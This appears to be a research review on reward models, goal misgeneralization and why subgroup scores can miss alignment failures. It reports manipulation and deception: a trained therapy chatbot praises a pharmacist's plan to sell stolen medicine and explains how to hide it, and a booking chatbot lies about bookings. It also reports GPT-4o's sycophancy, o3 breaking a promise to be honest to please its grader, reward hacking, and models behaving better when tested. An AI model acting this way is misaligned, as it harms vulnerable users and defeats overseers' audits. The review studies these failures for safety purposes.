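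The researchers then used six reward models to guide a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, through best-of-16 sampling and PPO. A larger language model scored from 0 to 1 how well the answers met each user's wishes. Without guidance, the small model averaged 0.14.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Result, best-of-16 | Result, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.23 | 0.33 |
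| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.22 | 0.33 |

Ma and colleagues report that their benchmark has a "significantly higher correlation" with trained-model quality than earlier personalized benchmarks. The rank correlations were 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with at most 0.09 and 0.14 for the earlier benchmarks. But with six reward models, about a quarter of random orderings would reach 0.37. Ma and colleagues respond that they measured each reward model's accuracy on hundreds of examples, which makes the individual accuracies precise but doesn't increase the number of reward models. The least accurate reward model also produced the second-best language model under both methods, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that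 the benchmark is a faithful predictor.

The table does show that harder optimization can magnify differences between reward models. The best and worst results were 0.05 apart with best-of-16 and 0.26 apart with PPO, which the researchers ran without a penalty for moving away from the original model. With PPO, two reward models that had helped a little in best-of-16 left the language model worse than it started.

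For Skywork-V2-8B, accuracy in an area was no better a predictor of the language model's result there. The reward model was most accurate on questions about society and culture, at 72%, but the language model's result on them fell from 0.14 to 0.02. On lifestyle questions, the reward model's accuracy was 67%, and the language model's result rose from 0.15 to 0.36.

### The missing study

No published study appears to measure reward models' accuracy for minority groups and then test whether the language models trained with them have more alignment failures. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested reward models for social bias but did not train language models with them.

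*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to this question. The researchers tested reward models on questions about the knowledge, values, safety norms and idioms of ten cultures, and trained the same language model with 17 different reward models. Reward models' accuracy on the cultural questions explained more than 60% of the variation in how well the trained models did on other cultural tests, while accuracy on a general benchmark translated into many languages explained less than 10%. The cultural score therefore contained information that the general score lacked, as the early-warning hypothesis requires. But it predicted performance on the same kind of task, and the researchers didn't test whether reward models with poor cultural scores also led to more dishonesty or unsafe behavior.

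Two studies of general training suggest that a reward model's shortcuts may predict the trained model's behavior better than group averages do. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that reward models with higher benchmark scores did not always produce better language models, and that vulnerability to exploitation mattered more. Responses kept getting longer during training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but their length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing a response. On one dataset, their accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the trained models, partly because all of them scored between 73% and 76%. Scoring them on the soundness of their reasoning as well as accuracy raised the correlation to 0.95. A reward model that picks the right answer for the wrong reason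 still does well on an accuracy test, but it may fail when that reason no longer leads to the right answer.

A narrow flaw can also spread within the reward model itself. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models on a narrow set of harmful preferences and found that the models' preferences also reversed in unrelated areas, with little loss of general capability. Training on harmless data did not have this effect, and language models trained on the same harmful preferences changed much less. This shows that a narrow flaw and a broad one can have the same cause, but the researchers created the flaw by rewarding harmful answers. If a reward model serves a group badly because it was trained on few of that group's comparisons, that weakness may not spread to other areas.

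## Do rare cases decide which goal a model learns?

An agent's wrong goal, like a reward model's shortcut, can stay hidden until someone tests the right case. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. The layout changed from maze to maze, but the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. It could still find its way through unfamiliar mazes, so it had kept its skills but learned the wrong goal.

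In goal misgeneralization, a model stays capable after a distribution shift but pursues a different goal from the intended one. Langosco and colleagues argue that this may be more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, such as getting stuck behind a wall, because the model uses its skills to bring about the wrong outcome.

Another of their experiments used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end. They also made the wall at the end permeable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far, which suggests it had learned to move right. Such an agent can still hit the coin by accident, so it can score fairly well despite having the wrong goal. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*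 (2023), a similar agent collected the coin in 59% of 50,000 levels with random coin positions.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent pursued the coin far more reliably, even though "run to the right" still worked in nearly all levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere.

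### Distinguishing levels and regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied how rare the exceptions can be before training fails. In the paper, a level is one maze, with its walls, starting point and cheese. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the reward it collects, with later rewards counting slightly less.

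A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the intended one, as in levels with the cheese in the corner. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the wrong goal falls short of the best possible return for the intended goal by at least a certain amount, $C$. Distinguishing levels play the same role for an agent's goal as a waterbird in a forest does for a classifier.

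An unusual level does not always distinguish between the goal of reaching the cheese and the goal of going to the corner. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy earns zero reward, so the level provides no evidence against going to the corner, even when the cheese is elsewhere.

The researchers measure failure by regret, the shortfall from the best possible policy, calculated here for each level:

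$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\theta$ is the level and $V$ is the average return. If the best policy earns 0.9 on a level and the mouse earns 0.2, the mouse's regret is 0.7. On a maze that no policy can solve, every policy has a regret of zero.

### Why a high average allows the wrong goal

Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels, but in practice it stops short of the maximum. Suppose it can end with any policy whose average return is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ the larger share in use, with all returns between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can end with a policy that fully pursues the wrong goal and has regret of more than $\beta C$ in use.

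To prove this, they construct such a policy. It does whatever is best for the wrong goal on every level and, on distinguishing levels, does so in a way that costs more than $C$. On non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing, by definition. On distinguishing levels it can lose at most 1, and these make up only a share $\alpha$ of training, so

$$\text{regret in training} \le \alpha \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{regret in use} > \beta C$$

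For example, if $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 1%, $\beta$ is 90% and $C$ is 0.5, the policy loses no more than 0.01 in training but over 0.45 in use.

The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is, because it ignores which policies training tends to find. A larger share of distinguishing levels puts a tighter limit on regret on those levels. If they make up a share $\alpha$ of all levels and have average regret $r$, they add $\alpha r$ to the overall average. Regret is never negative, so other levels can't offset this, and keeping the overall average within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ means $r$ can't exceed $\varepsilon/\alpha$. With a tolerance of 1%, a share of 10% limits average regret on distinguishing levels to 0.1. A share of 1% gives a limit of 1, which regret can't exceed anyway.

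### Why minimizing the worst regret rules it out

The alternative is to choose the policy whose regret is lowest on the mix of levels that is worst for it:

$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

where $\Lambda$ can be any mix of the available levels. In training, an adversary, which is an algorithm that selects levels, looks for the mix on which the current policy has the most regret. If the mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary selects levels with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

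Theorem 2 is that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum also has a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in use. The proof takes two steps. First, the mix of levels in use is one of those the adversary could have chosen, so regret in use can't be larger than the worst regret. Second, the lowest possible worst regret is zero, because a policy that can see which level it is in can act perfectly on each one. Therefore

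$$G(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{use}}) \le \max_\Lambda G(\pi;\Lambda) \le \varepsilon$$

The share $\alpha$ doesn't appear in this result, so distinguishing levels can in principle be extremely rare in the original data, provided the adversary can find them. If the adversary comes only within $\eta$ of the worst regret, the guarantee weakens to $\varepsilon + \eta$. The researchers also proved the converse, that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best on every possible mix must nearly minimize the worst regret.

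### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three mazes on a 13-by-13 grid. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

| World | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Distinguishing levels | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
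| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese away from the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

With smaller shares, agents from ordinary training did well on the usual levels but badly on distinguishing levels, where they still reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. This is good evidence that they had learned the wrong goal and weren't simply lost.

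For regret-based training, the researchers used two existing methods, PLR and ACCEL. Both keep a collection of 4,096 levels, estimate the agent's regret on each, and train mostly on those with the highest regret. PLR can only reuse levels it has already drawn from the training mix. ACCEL also makes edited copies, for example by moving a wall. In the main experiments, these edits never moved the cheese out of the corner or off the dish, so ACCEL could produce new distinguishing levels only from existing ones.

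In the corner world, every regret-based version succeeded with a 1% share of distinguishing levels, where ordinary training failed. The strongest version, ACCEL with exact regret, was robust in all three worlds even at 0.001%. At that share, ordinary training in the two cheese worlds would include only about 16 distinguishing levels among roughly 1.6 million. Weaker versions failed when the share was too small because the adversary rarely found a distinguishing level.

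Calculating exact regret requires a program that can solve every maze, and developers have no equivalent for most real tasks. The practical versions instead estimated regret by comparing the agent's recent return with its highest past return on the same level. This worked badly for keys and chests. The agent seldom did well by chance on levels with few chests, so its best past return was low and its regret seemed small. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Some of the more successful mice also still failed when the cheese was in particular positions.

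### Why there is no fixed safe share

The 2% that sufficed in CoinRun would have been too little in two of these worlds, and even within one world the threshold was higher when the cue was more obvious. In the dish world, the researchers had marked the dish's position six times in the mouse's input and the cheese's only once. When they marked both once, ordinary training was fairly robust even with a small share of exceptions.

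Longer training can also help. With a 0.1% share in the dish world, ordinary training gradually corrected the wrong goal when it continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, ordinary training did not reach the level of most regret-based versions at 200 million steps, even after 1.5 billion.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, offer a theory of why rarity causes delay. They analyze an idealized learner that weighs a policy's regret against its complexity. A simple policy with more regret wins at first, and a more complex one with less regret overtakes it after about $n$ episodes, where

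$$\frac{n}{\ln n} = \frac{\text{difference in complexity}}{\text{difference in regret}}$$

"Go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" differ in regret only on distinguishing levels, where the cheese is not in the corner, so the difference shrinks in proportion to the share of those levels. Suppose the difference in complexity is 200 and the wrong goal adds 0.5 regret on each distinguishing level. The right policy is then favored after about 43,000 episodes if 10% of levels are distinguishing, and after about 527,000 if 1% are.

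Nobody has established how closely real training follows the idealized learner, so the formula is not an exact forecast. But the order of events it predicts did occur in a version of the corner world without inner walls. Even when 60% of levels had the cheese in a random place, the mouse typically first learned to head for the corner, collecting the cheese only if it was on the way, and later learned to go to the cheese. A developer who stopped training early could therefore get a model with the wrong goal, even though most levels were of the kind meant to prevent it.

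### What regret-based training takes for granted

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 2 applies only if developers can train on distinguishing levels and reward the right behavior there. The first assumption is reasonable for mazes, which can be simulated, but the second can fail in any environment, because a reward that works well in ordinary situations may be wrong in rare ones. If the reward for reaching the cheese were faulty whenever the cheese was away from the corner, the adversary would concentrate training on the faulty reward.

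If $\alpha$ is zero, the original mix contains no distinguishing levels, so there is usually nothing to amplify. The exception was a version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese anywhere, which succeeded even then. But its designers had to know that the cheese's position was worth varying, and a developer who doesn't suspect a shortcut may not think to vary it.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that if two substantially different goals fit the training environment equally well, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. Which goal the agent learns then depends on its architecture and history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given color and shape, then offered them pairs of other objects. Shape usually mattered more than color.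 Color mattered more in a similar test by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young also found that when they trained an agent on a second goal, preferences from the first persisted.

Language models can learn a wrong rule in the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on multiple-choice mathematics problems whose correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but no example distinguished solving the problem from choosing A. On new problems with shuffled answers, the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%, and it chose A 94% of the time. Larger models from the Qwen2.5 family stayed accurate. This fits the theory, because a lack of distinguishing cases makes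 the wrong rule possible but not inevitable.

Some models still worked out the right answer and then chose A. Qwen2.5-3B did this in about 66% of the test problems according to a language model judge, and in 19% according to a stricter check for the correct number in its reasoning. The true rate is uncertain, but both figures suggest that the model kept some of its mathematical ability and learned a bad rule for choosing.

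### Why regret is different from loss

Training on the levels where the agent earns the least reward can fail because some of those levels may be impossible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this by replacing the adversary's regret estimate with low return. In the corner world, typically about 80% of the levels the adversary collected were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated levels with the cheese in the corner. The agents then did badly even on ordinary levels, probably because they almost never received a reward to learn from.

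Noisy judgments can cause the same problem for reward models. Suppose a preference dataset contains factual questions, on which judges always agree, and contested questions, on which they split 55 to 45. The lowest possible error on the contested questions is then 45%.

| | Error, factual | Error, contested | Worst error | Regret, factual | Regret, contested | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
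| Model X | 20% | 45% | 45% | 20 points | 0 points | 20 points |
| Model Y | 2% | 47% | 47% | 2 points | 2 points | 2 points |

A developer who minimizes the worst error chooses Model X, which gets a fifth of the factual questions wrong, while one who minimizes the worst regret chooses Model Y. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, proved that the difference can be large. In their example with one noiseless and one noisy distribution, minimizing the worst loss gives a worst regret of 0.21, while minimizing the worst regret lowers it to 0.03. They also point out that neither method does better on every distribution.

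Group DRO, the worst-group training method used on Waterbirds, minimizes raw loss. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) warns that such methods can be sensitive to uneven noise when groups differ substantially. Using regret instead requires estimating the lowest achievable loss for each group, which for preferences means estimating the group's agreement ceiling.

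### When is a minority preference a distinguishing case?

The closest match to a misplaced piece of cheese is a pair of answers in which judges agree that the longer one is worse. A reward model that gets many such pairs wrong has probably learned the length shortcut, especially if it does well on similar pairs where the longer answer is better. Success on those similar pairs helps distinguish a wrong rule from a lack of ability, much like the check that the mouse still reached the corner.

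Rare cases don't always distinguish one possible goal from another. Suppose very few comparisons involve tenancy law in Swahili, and the longer answer is better in all of them. A reward model that relies on length would score 100% on them, as would one that always recognizes the better answer. If a model scored badly because it had too little Swahili data, its score wouldn't show whether it relied on length.

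A minority with different tastes fits the analogy only if the model is supposed to recognize whose preferences apply. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider an agent that can't tell which of two levels it is in, when no policy is best for both. Such an agent can't avoid some regret, and a chatbot that can't tell who is asking has a similar problem.

Suppose 90% of a chatbot's users want a detailed answer and 10% want a brief one. Each user's satisfaction is 1 if they get the kind they want and 0 otherwise. Always giving the detailed answer yields an average satisfaction of 0.9 but a regret of 1 for the minority. Minimizing the worst regret means choosing between the two kinds at random with equal probability, which gives both groups a regret of 0.5 and lowers average satisfaction to 0.5. The theorem's guarantee for hidden levels weakens by this loss of 0.4. If users can say which kind of answer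 they want, the chatbot can satisfy everyone, and ignoring the request becomes an error. A low minority score reveals a wrong goal only if the intended goal includes serving that minority differently and the model has the information to do so.

The maze experiments support measuring performance on distinguishing cases separately, because a mouse with the wrong goal can still have an excellent average score. They are weaker evidence that performance on these cases predicts any other failure. The same generator produced the rare distinguishing levels in training and the distinguishing levels in the final tests, so a low score on the training levels was an early observation of the same failure.

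The multiple-choice experiment comes closer to a test of prediction, because the tendency to choose A spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time after training on the biased mathematics problems, compared with 27% after training on shuffled ones. A developer who had tested the model on shuffled mathematics would have had a warning. But Mishra and colleagues then trained the biased models for 200 more steps on shuffled mathematics, and in two of the three runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84% of the time on the other subjects. They conclude that a model can appear corrected on the kind of problem it was trained on and remain biased elsewhere. A good score on the known distinguishing cases is therefore much weaker evidence that the wrong rule has gone once developers have trained on those cases.

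## Which alignment failures would subgroup scores miss?

A model can score well on a subgroup while harming its members. This can happen if the score comes from the members' own ratings and the model has learned to get good ratings in harmful ways. It can also happen if an audit divides people into the wrong groups, or tests only situations where the model behaves well.

### Manipulating 2% of users

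*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a chatbot learns when a few of its users reward bad advice. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to write more replies like those in the top-rated sixteenth of conversations and fewer like those in the lowest-rated sixteenth, then collected new conversations. They stopped when ratings no longer rose.

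In the main experiment, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users who told it about problems such as gambling, drinking or an urge to steal. It also saw a short profile of each user. Most profiles described independent people, who rewarded sound advice. The rest described people who were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and who gave high ratings when it encouraged the harmful behavior. The researchers call these users "gameable".

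When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them and still gave everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers saw little sign that the effect would weaken with smaller shares. In a sample conversation from the therapy setting, a very trusting pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot praised the plan and explained how to hide it.

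On Waterbirds, models with standard training did poorly on small groups because the rule that worked for the majority was wrong for them. Here the profiles let the chatbot follow a different rule for each kind of user, so it can exploit the minority without scoring any worse with the majority. Some invented ratings show the effect on subgroup scores.

| Chatbot's behavior | Rating from independent users (98%) | Rating from gameable users (2%) | Average rating | Average minus gameable users' rating |
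|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 8 | 5 | 7.94 | 2.94 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 3 | 9 | 3.12 | −5.88 |
| Encouragement for gameable users only | 8 | 9 | 8.02 | −0.98 |

The manipulative chatbot in the last row has both the best average rating and the best worst-group rating (8, compared with 5 for the honest chatbot). A developer who tracked the gameable users' satisfaction would see a low score disappear just as the harm began. If researchers tested the early-warning hypothesis with satisfaction ratings and counted manipulation as the later failure, $c$ could therefore be negative. The honest chatbot would score higher on an independent measure, such as a clinician's judgment of the advice.

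Manipulation raises the average rating in this example by only 0.08, but the way the researchers chose training examples could magnify this gain. If all the gameable users' conversations were in the top-rated sixteenth, that 2% of conversations would make up 32% of the thumbs-up examples.

The chatbot learned to target gameable users even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In one variant, the profiles described gameable users as liking red and the others as liking blue, with details such as a lucky red armband. The chatbot learned faster with these profiles than with the original ones. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may at first make the chatbot more careful.

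In another variant, both kinds of user opened with the same messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart from the conversation that followed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. The non-gameable users would presumably have rated the harmful conversations poorly, so inaccurate targeting leaves evidence in the ratings that accurate targeting does not. Half of the users in these variants were gameable, so the results don't show that the chatbot could have learned such cues if only 2% were.

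### Remedies that hid the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing public safety data into the training data. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users regardless of merit.

Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. After training with 2% gameable users, the chatbot's scores were no different from the original model's. One of the sycophancy tests consists of quiz questions with an added hint, such as a wrong answer that the user believes. It contains nothing like a trusting gambler asking for permission, so nothing in it would prompt the chatbot to behave as it did with gameable users.

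The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, review the conversations and keep harmful ones out of the thumbs-up examples. The researchers tried four versions of this filter, which often reduced harm, but none was clearly best. In one setting, users wanted to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking tool always failed. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. It stopped lying when the filter was added, but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. The researchers had told GPT-4o-mini that hiding errors from the user counted as deception.

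The experiments show that targeted manipulation can arise from ordinary training on ratings, but not how often it would, because language models played all the users. Similar harm emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. As evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF taught language models to convince people that wrong answers were right. But *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports problems with that study's design and a failure to replicate its results in the one setting tested.

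### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Better evidence that ratings can reward the wrong behavior comes from real users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

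The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality had generally looked good. Its safety tests concentrated on harm that malicious users might do, and none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

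OpenAI has not published the ratings by group, so nobody outside the company can check whether some groups disliked the update. But dividing the ratings by age or country would not have revealed the problem if most people in every group enjoyed the flattery. A direct test for flattery could have revealed it. In one benchmark that Williams and colleagues used, a model gives feedback on the same poem or argument with and without being told that the user wrote it. A model that praises the work more when told the user wrote it is flattering them, whether or not users like it.

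OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawal, correctly noted that no single default personality could suit ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. But serving each user's taste more closely would not have fixed the sycophancy, because it would have given the most flattery to the users who rewarded it most. If 2% of those users were gameable, that would be 10 million people.

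The case is limited evidence because the account is the company's own, contains no test results, and does not isolate the effect of the ratings. The flattery was also widespread, which helps explain why OpenAI noticed it within days. A model that flattered only one user in fifty might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Models that seek reward

Flattery and manipulation are particular ways of earning a good rating. A model could also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. The grader may be a person, a reward model or a program that runs tests on code. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model bases its behavior on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

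As long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave identically. Adding ordinary distinguishing cases to the training data, such as mazes with the cheese in different places, doesn't separate them either, because a reward-seeking agent that is rewarded for reaching the cheese will go to it wherever it is. The two models behave differently only where they believe the grader rewards something other than what the developer intends.

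Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, from an imaginary world in which the grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer another. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. If $R_1$ is how often a coding style appears when the grader supposedly likes it and users don't, and $R_2$ is how often it appears when the preferences are the other way round, the measure is

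$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means that the model follows the grader more than the users. The researchers describe both sides' preferences because a model given only the grader's might reasonably treat them as the users' preferences too. They keep these descriptions out of the prompt because a capable model may recognize them as a test.

They first checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. They then applied it to saved versions of o3, an OpenAI model, from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its work only by breaking the promise.

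| Version of o3 | Promise broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Believing that the grader rewarded task completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late version. As training went on, the models also followed the grader's preferences on neutral matters of style more, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks, though the trend varied in strength between tasks. Their choices between users and the company's leadership changed comparatively little.

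These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model OpenAI released. The result may not apply to other models either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a small project for a training course, but it is a reason not to assume reinforcement learning always has this result.

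### Why varied training might favor it

Varying the training tasks could encourage reward-seeking, even though developers usually do it to keep a model from relying on a narrow shortcut. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

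An invented example shows why. Suppose each environment has its own trick for earning reward, and a model is at first about 1,000 times as likely to use that trick as to reason about the grader. Training has 20 blocks, and each block doubles the weight of every strategy that succeeded in it. With one environment, both strategies double 20 times, so the trick stays about 1,000 times as likely. With ten environments, each trick doubles only twice, while reasoning about the grader works in all of them and doubles 20 times, which makes it about 260 times as likely as any one trick.

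A related formula, the Price equation, comes from evolutionary biology. If $s$ is how strongly a response shows a trait and $w$ is the factor by which training changes the response's probability, the trait's average changes by

$$\Delta \bar{s} = \mathrm{Cov}(w,s) + \mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta s]$$

The first term is positive when responses with the trait become more likely. If 10% of responses have a trait and training makes each of them 1.2 times as likely, the share rises to 12%, whether the trait caused the reward or only occurred alongside what did. The second term measures how the same response's trait score changes. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) removed the second term by training only the later layers of a language model and measuring traits in an earlier one. The equation then accurately described how internal features changed over 20 rounds of training on math problems.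 This result supports using the equation to account for change, but the experiment did not track reward-seeking.

The argument has an important gap, because doing what the developer intends also works across environments. Varied environments favor reward-seeking over narrow tricks, but they favor it over good intentions only where graders make mistakes or where reward-seeking is easier to learn. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise says it is far from certain that this kind of motivation will arise, and notes that some training techniques can help well-aligned motivations earn nearly as much reward.

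Subgroup scores might miss reward-seeking, though this is an inference, since no study described here compared reward-seeking models' scores across subgroups. Suppose Spanish-speaking doctors grade a model's answers to medical questions in Spanish. A model that seeks their approval will tend to learn what they approve of, as would a model that aims to help patients. Both models could score high in every group with a competent grader, with small gaps between those groups. The reward-seeking model might still give careless or misleading answers where it believes nobody will check.

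Reward-seeking could sometimes lower a subgroup score, because a model may misjudge what the graders of rare requests want. But Højmark and colleagues expect further training to reduce such mistakes, which would improve the score even though the model was still reward-seeking.

Test results can also be too favorable when a model recognizes that it is being tested. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* cites research by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute in which models that mentioned being tested appeared safer than they were. Such remarks roughly doubled between two versions of Olmo that differed only by about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. If a model behaves better whenever it notices a test, an auditor may see good scores for every group.

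### Wrong groups, wrong measures and untested situations

The therapy chatbot could pass an audit for three separate reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

The audit might use the wrong groups. Suppose the auditor measures harm correctly but divides users by country, and 2% of users in every country are gameable. Each country then has a harm rate of 2%, so the scores show no gap. Dividing users by age or income won't help either if the chatbot is targeting people who like red. The auditor should instead find harmful conversations first and then work out what the affected users have in common. At a 2% rate, a random sample of 150 conversations has about a 95% chance of including at least one harmful case. If the rate were one in 10,000, the same chance would require about 30,000 conversations, too many for a person to realistically read.

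The audit might also find the right group but use the wrong measure, such as satisfaction. Collecting more ratings would only make a misleading number more precise. The auditor needs evidence that doesn't depend on the user's approval, such as the booking system's records or what happened to the user months later. Language models can do some of the checking. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, the models distinguished harmful from harmless conversations fairly well in the therapy and political settings, but often missed subtle steering in the booking and advice settings.

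The judge also needs information about the user. When its input didn't show that a user was gullible, it often rated encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmless. The chatbot's reasoning was little help, because it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let concerns about behavior block a release even when user trials look good, so evidence other than approval can affect the decision.

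Finally, even an audit with the right groups and a sound measure will miss a failure that occurs only in situations it doesn't test. The sycophancy benchmarks included no vulnerable users with the problems that had triggered the chatbot's behavior, and a test that a model recognizes can't show how it acts when it believes nobody is checking. Testers therefore have to change the situation, as Højmark and colleagues did by changing what the models believed about their graders. Developers can also release a model in stages and watch how it behaves in real use. OpenAI said it would sometimes run a trial with volunteers before release, which covers more situations, but only those the volunteers bring.

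## Does training for the worst-served group improve generalization?

Most studies so far compare models without changing them, but two failures can occur together without a common cause. It is more informative to repair one failure and test whether the other improves. If a single flaw in a reward model causes errors both on a small group and elsewhere, removing the flaw should reduce both. Suppose a reward model relies on length, and a developer gives extra weight to comparisons in which the shorter answer won. If the model learns to judge content instead, it should also improve on subjects those comparisons didn't cover. If it only memorizes the comparisons, its score on them will rise but little else will change.

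A repair that helps only the group it targeted is therefore hard to interpret. The group's problem may have been unrelated to other failures, or the training may have raised the group's score without fixing the flaw.

### Maximizing the lowest reward

MaxMin-RLHF, proposed by Chakraborty and colleagues, first sorts users into groups without using group labels. The developer chooses the number of groups and creates a reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each user to the group whose reward model gives that user's choices the highest probability, then trains each reward model on its own users' comparisons. It repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model in rounds, each time finding the group with the lowest average reward and updating the language model to raise that reward.

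In the largest experiment, GPT-4 simulated users from pairs of groups with different preferences. For one pair, a single reward model trained on equal numbers of users from each group matched 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, the reward model matched 71.6% of the first group's choices and 42.0% of the second's.

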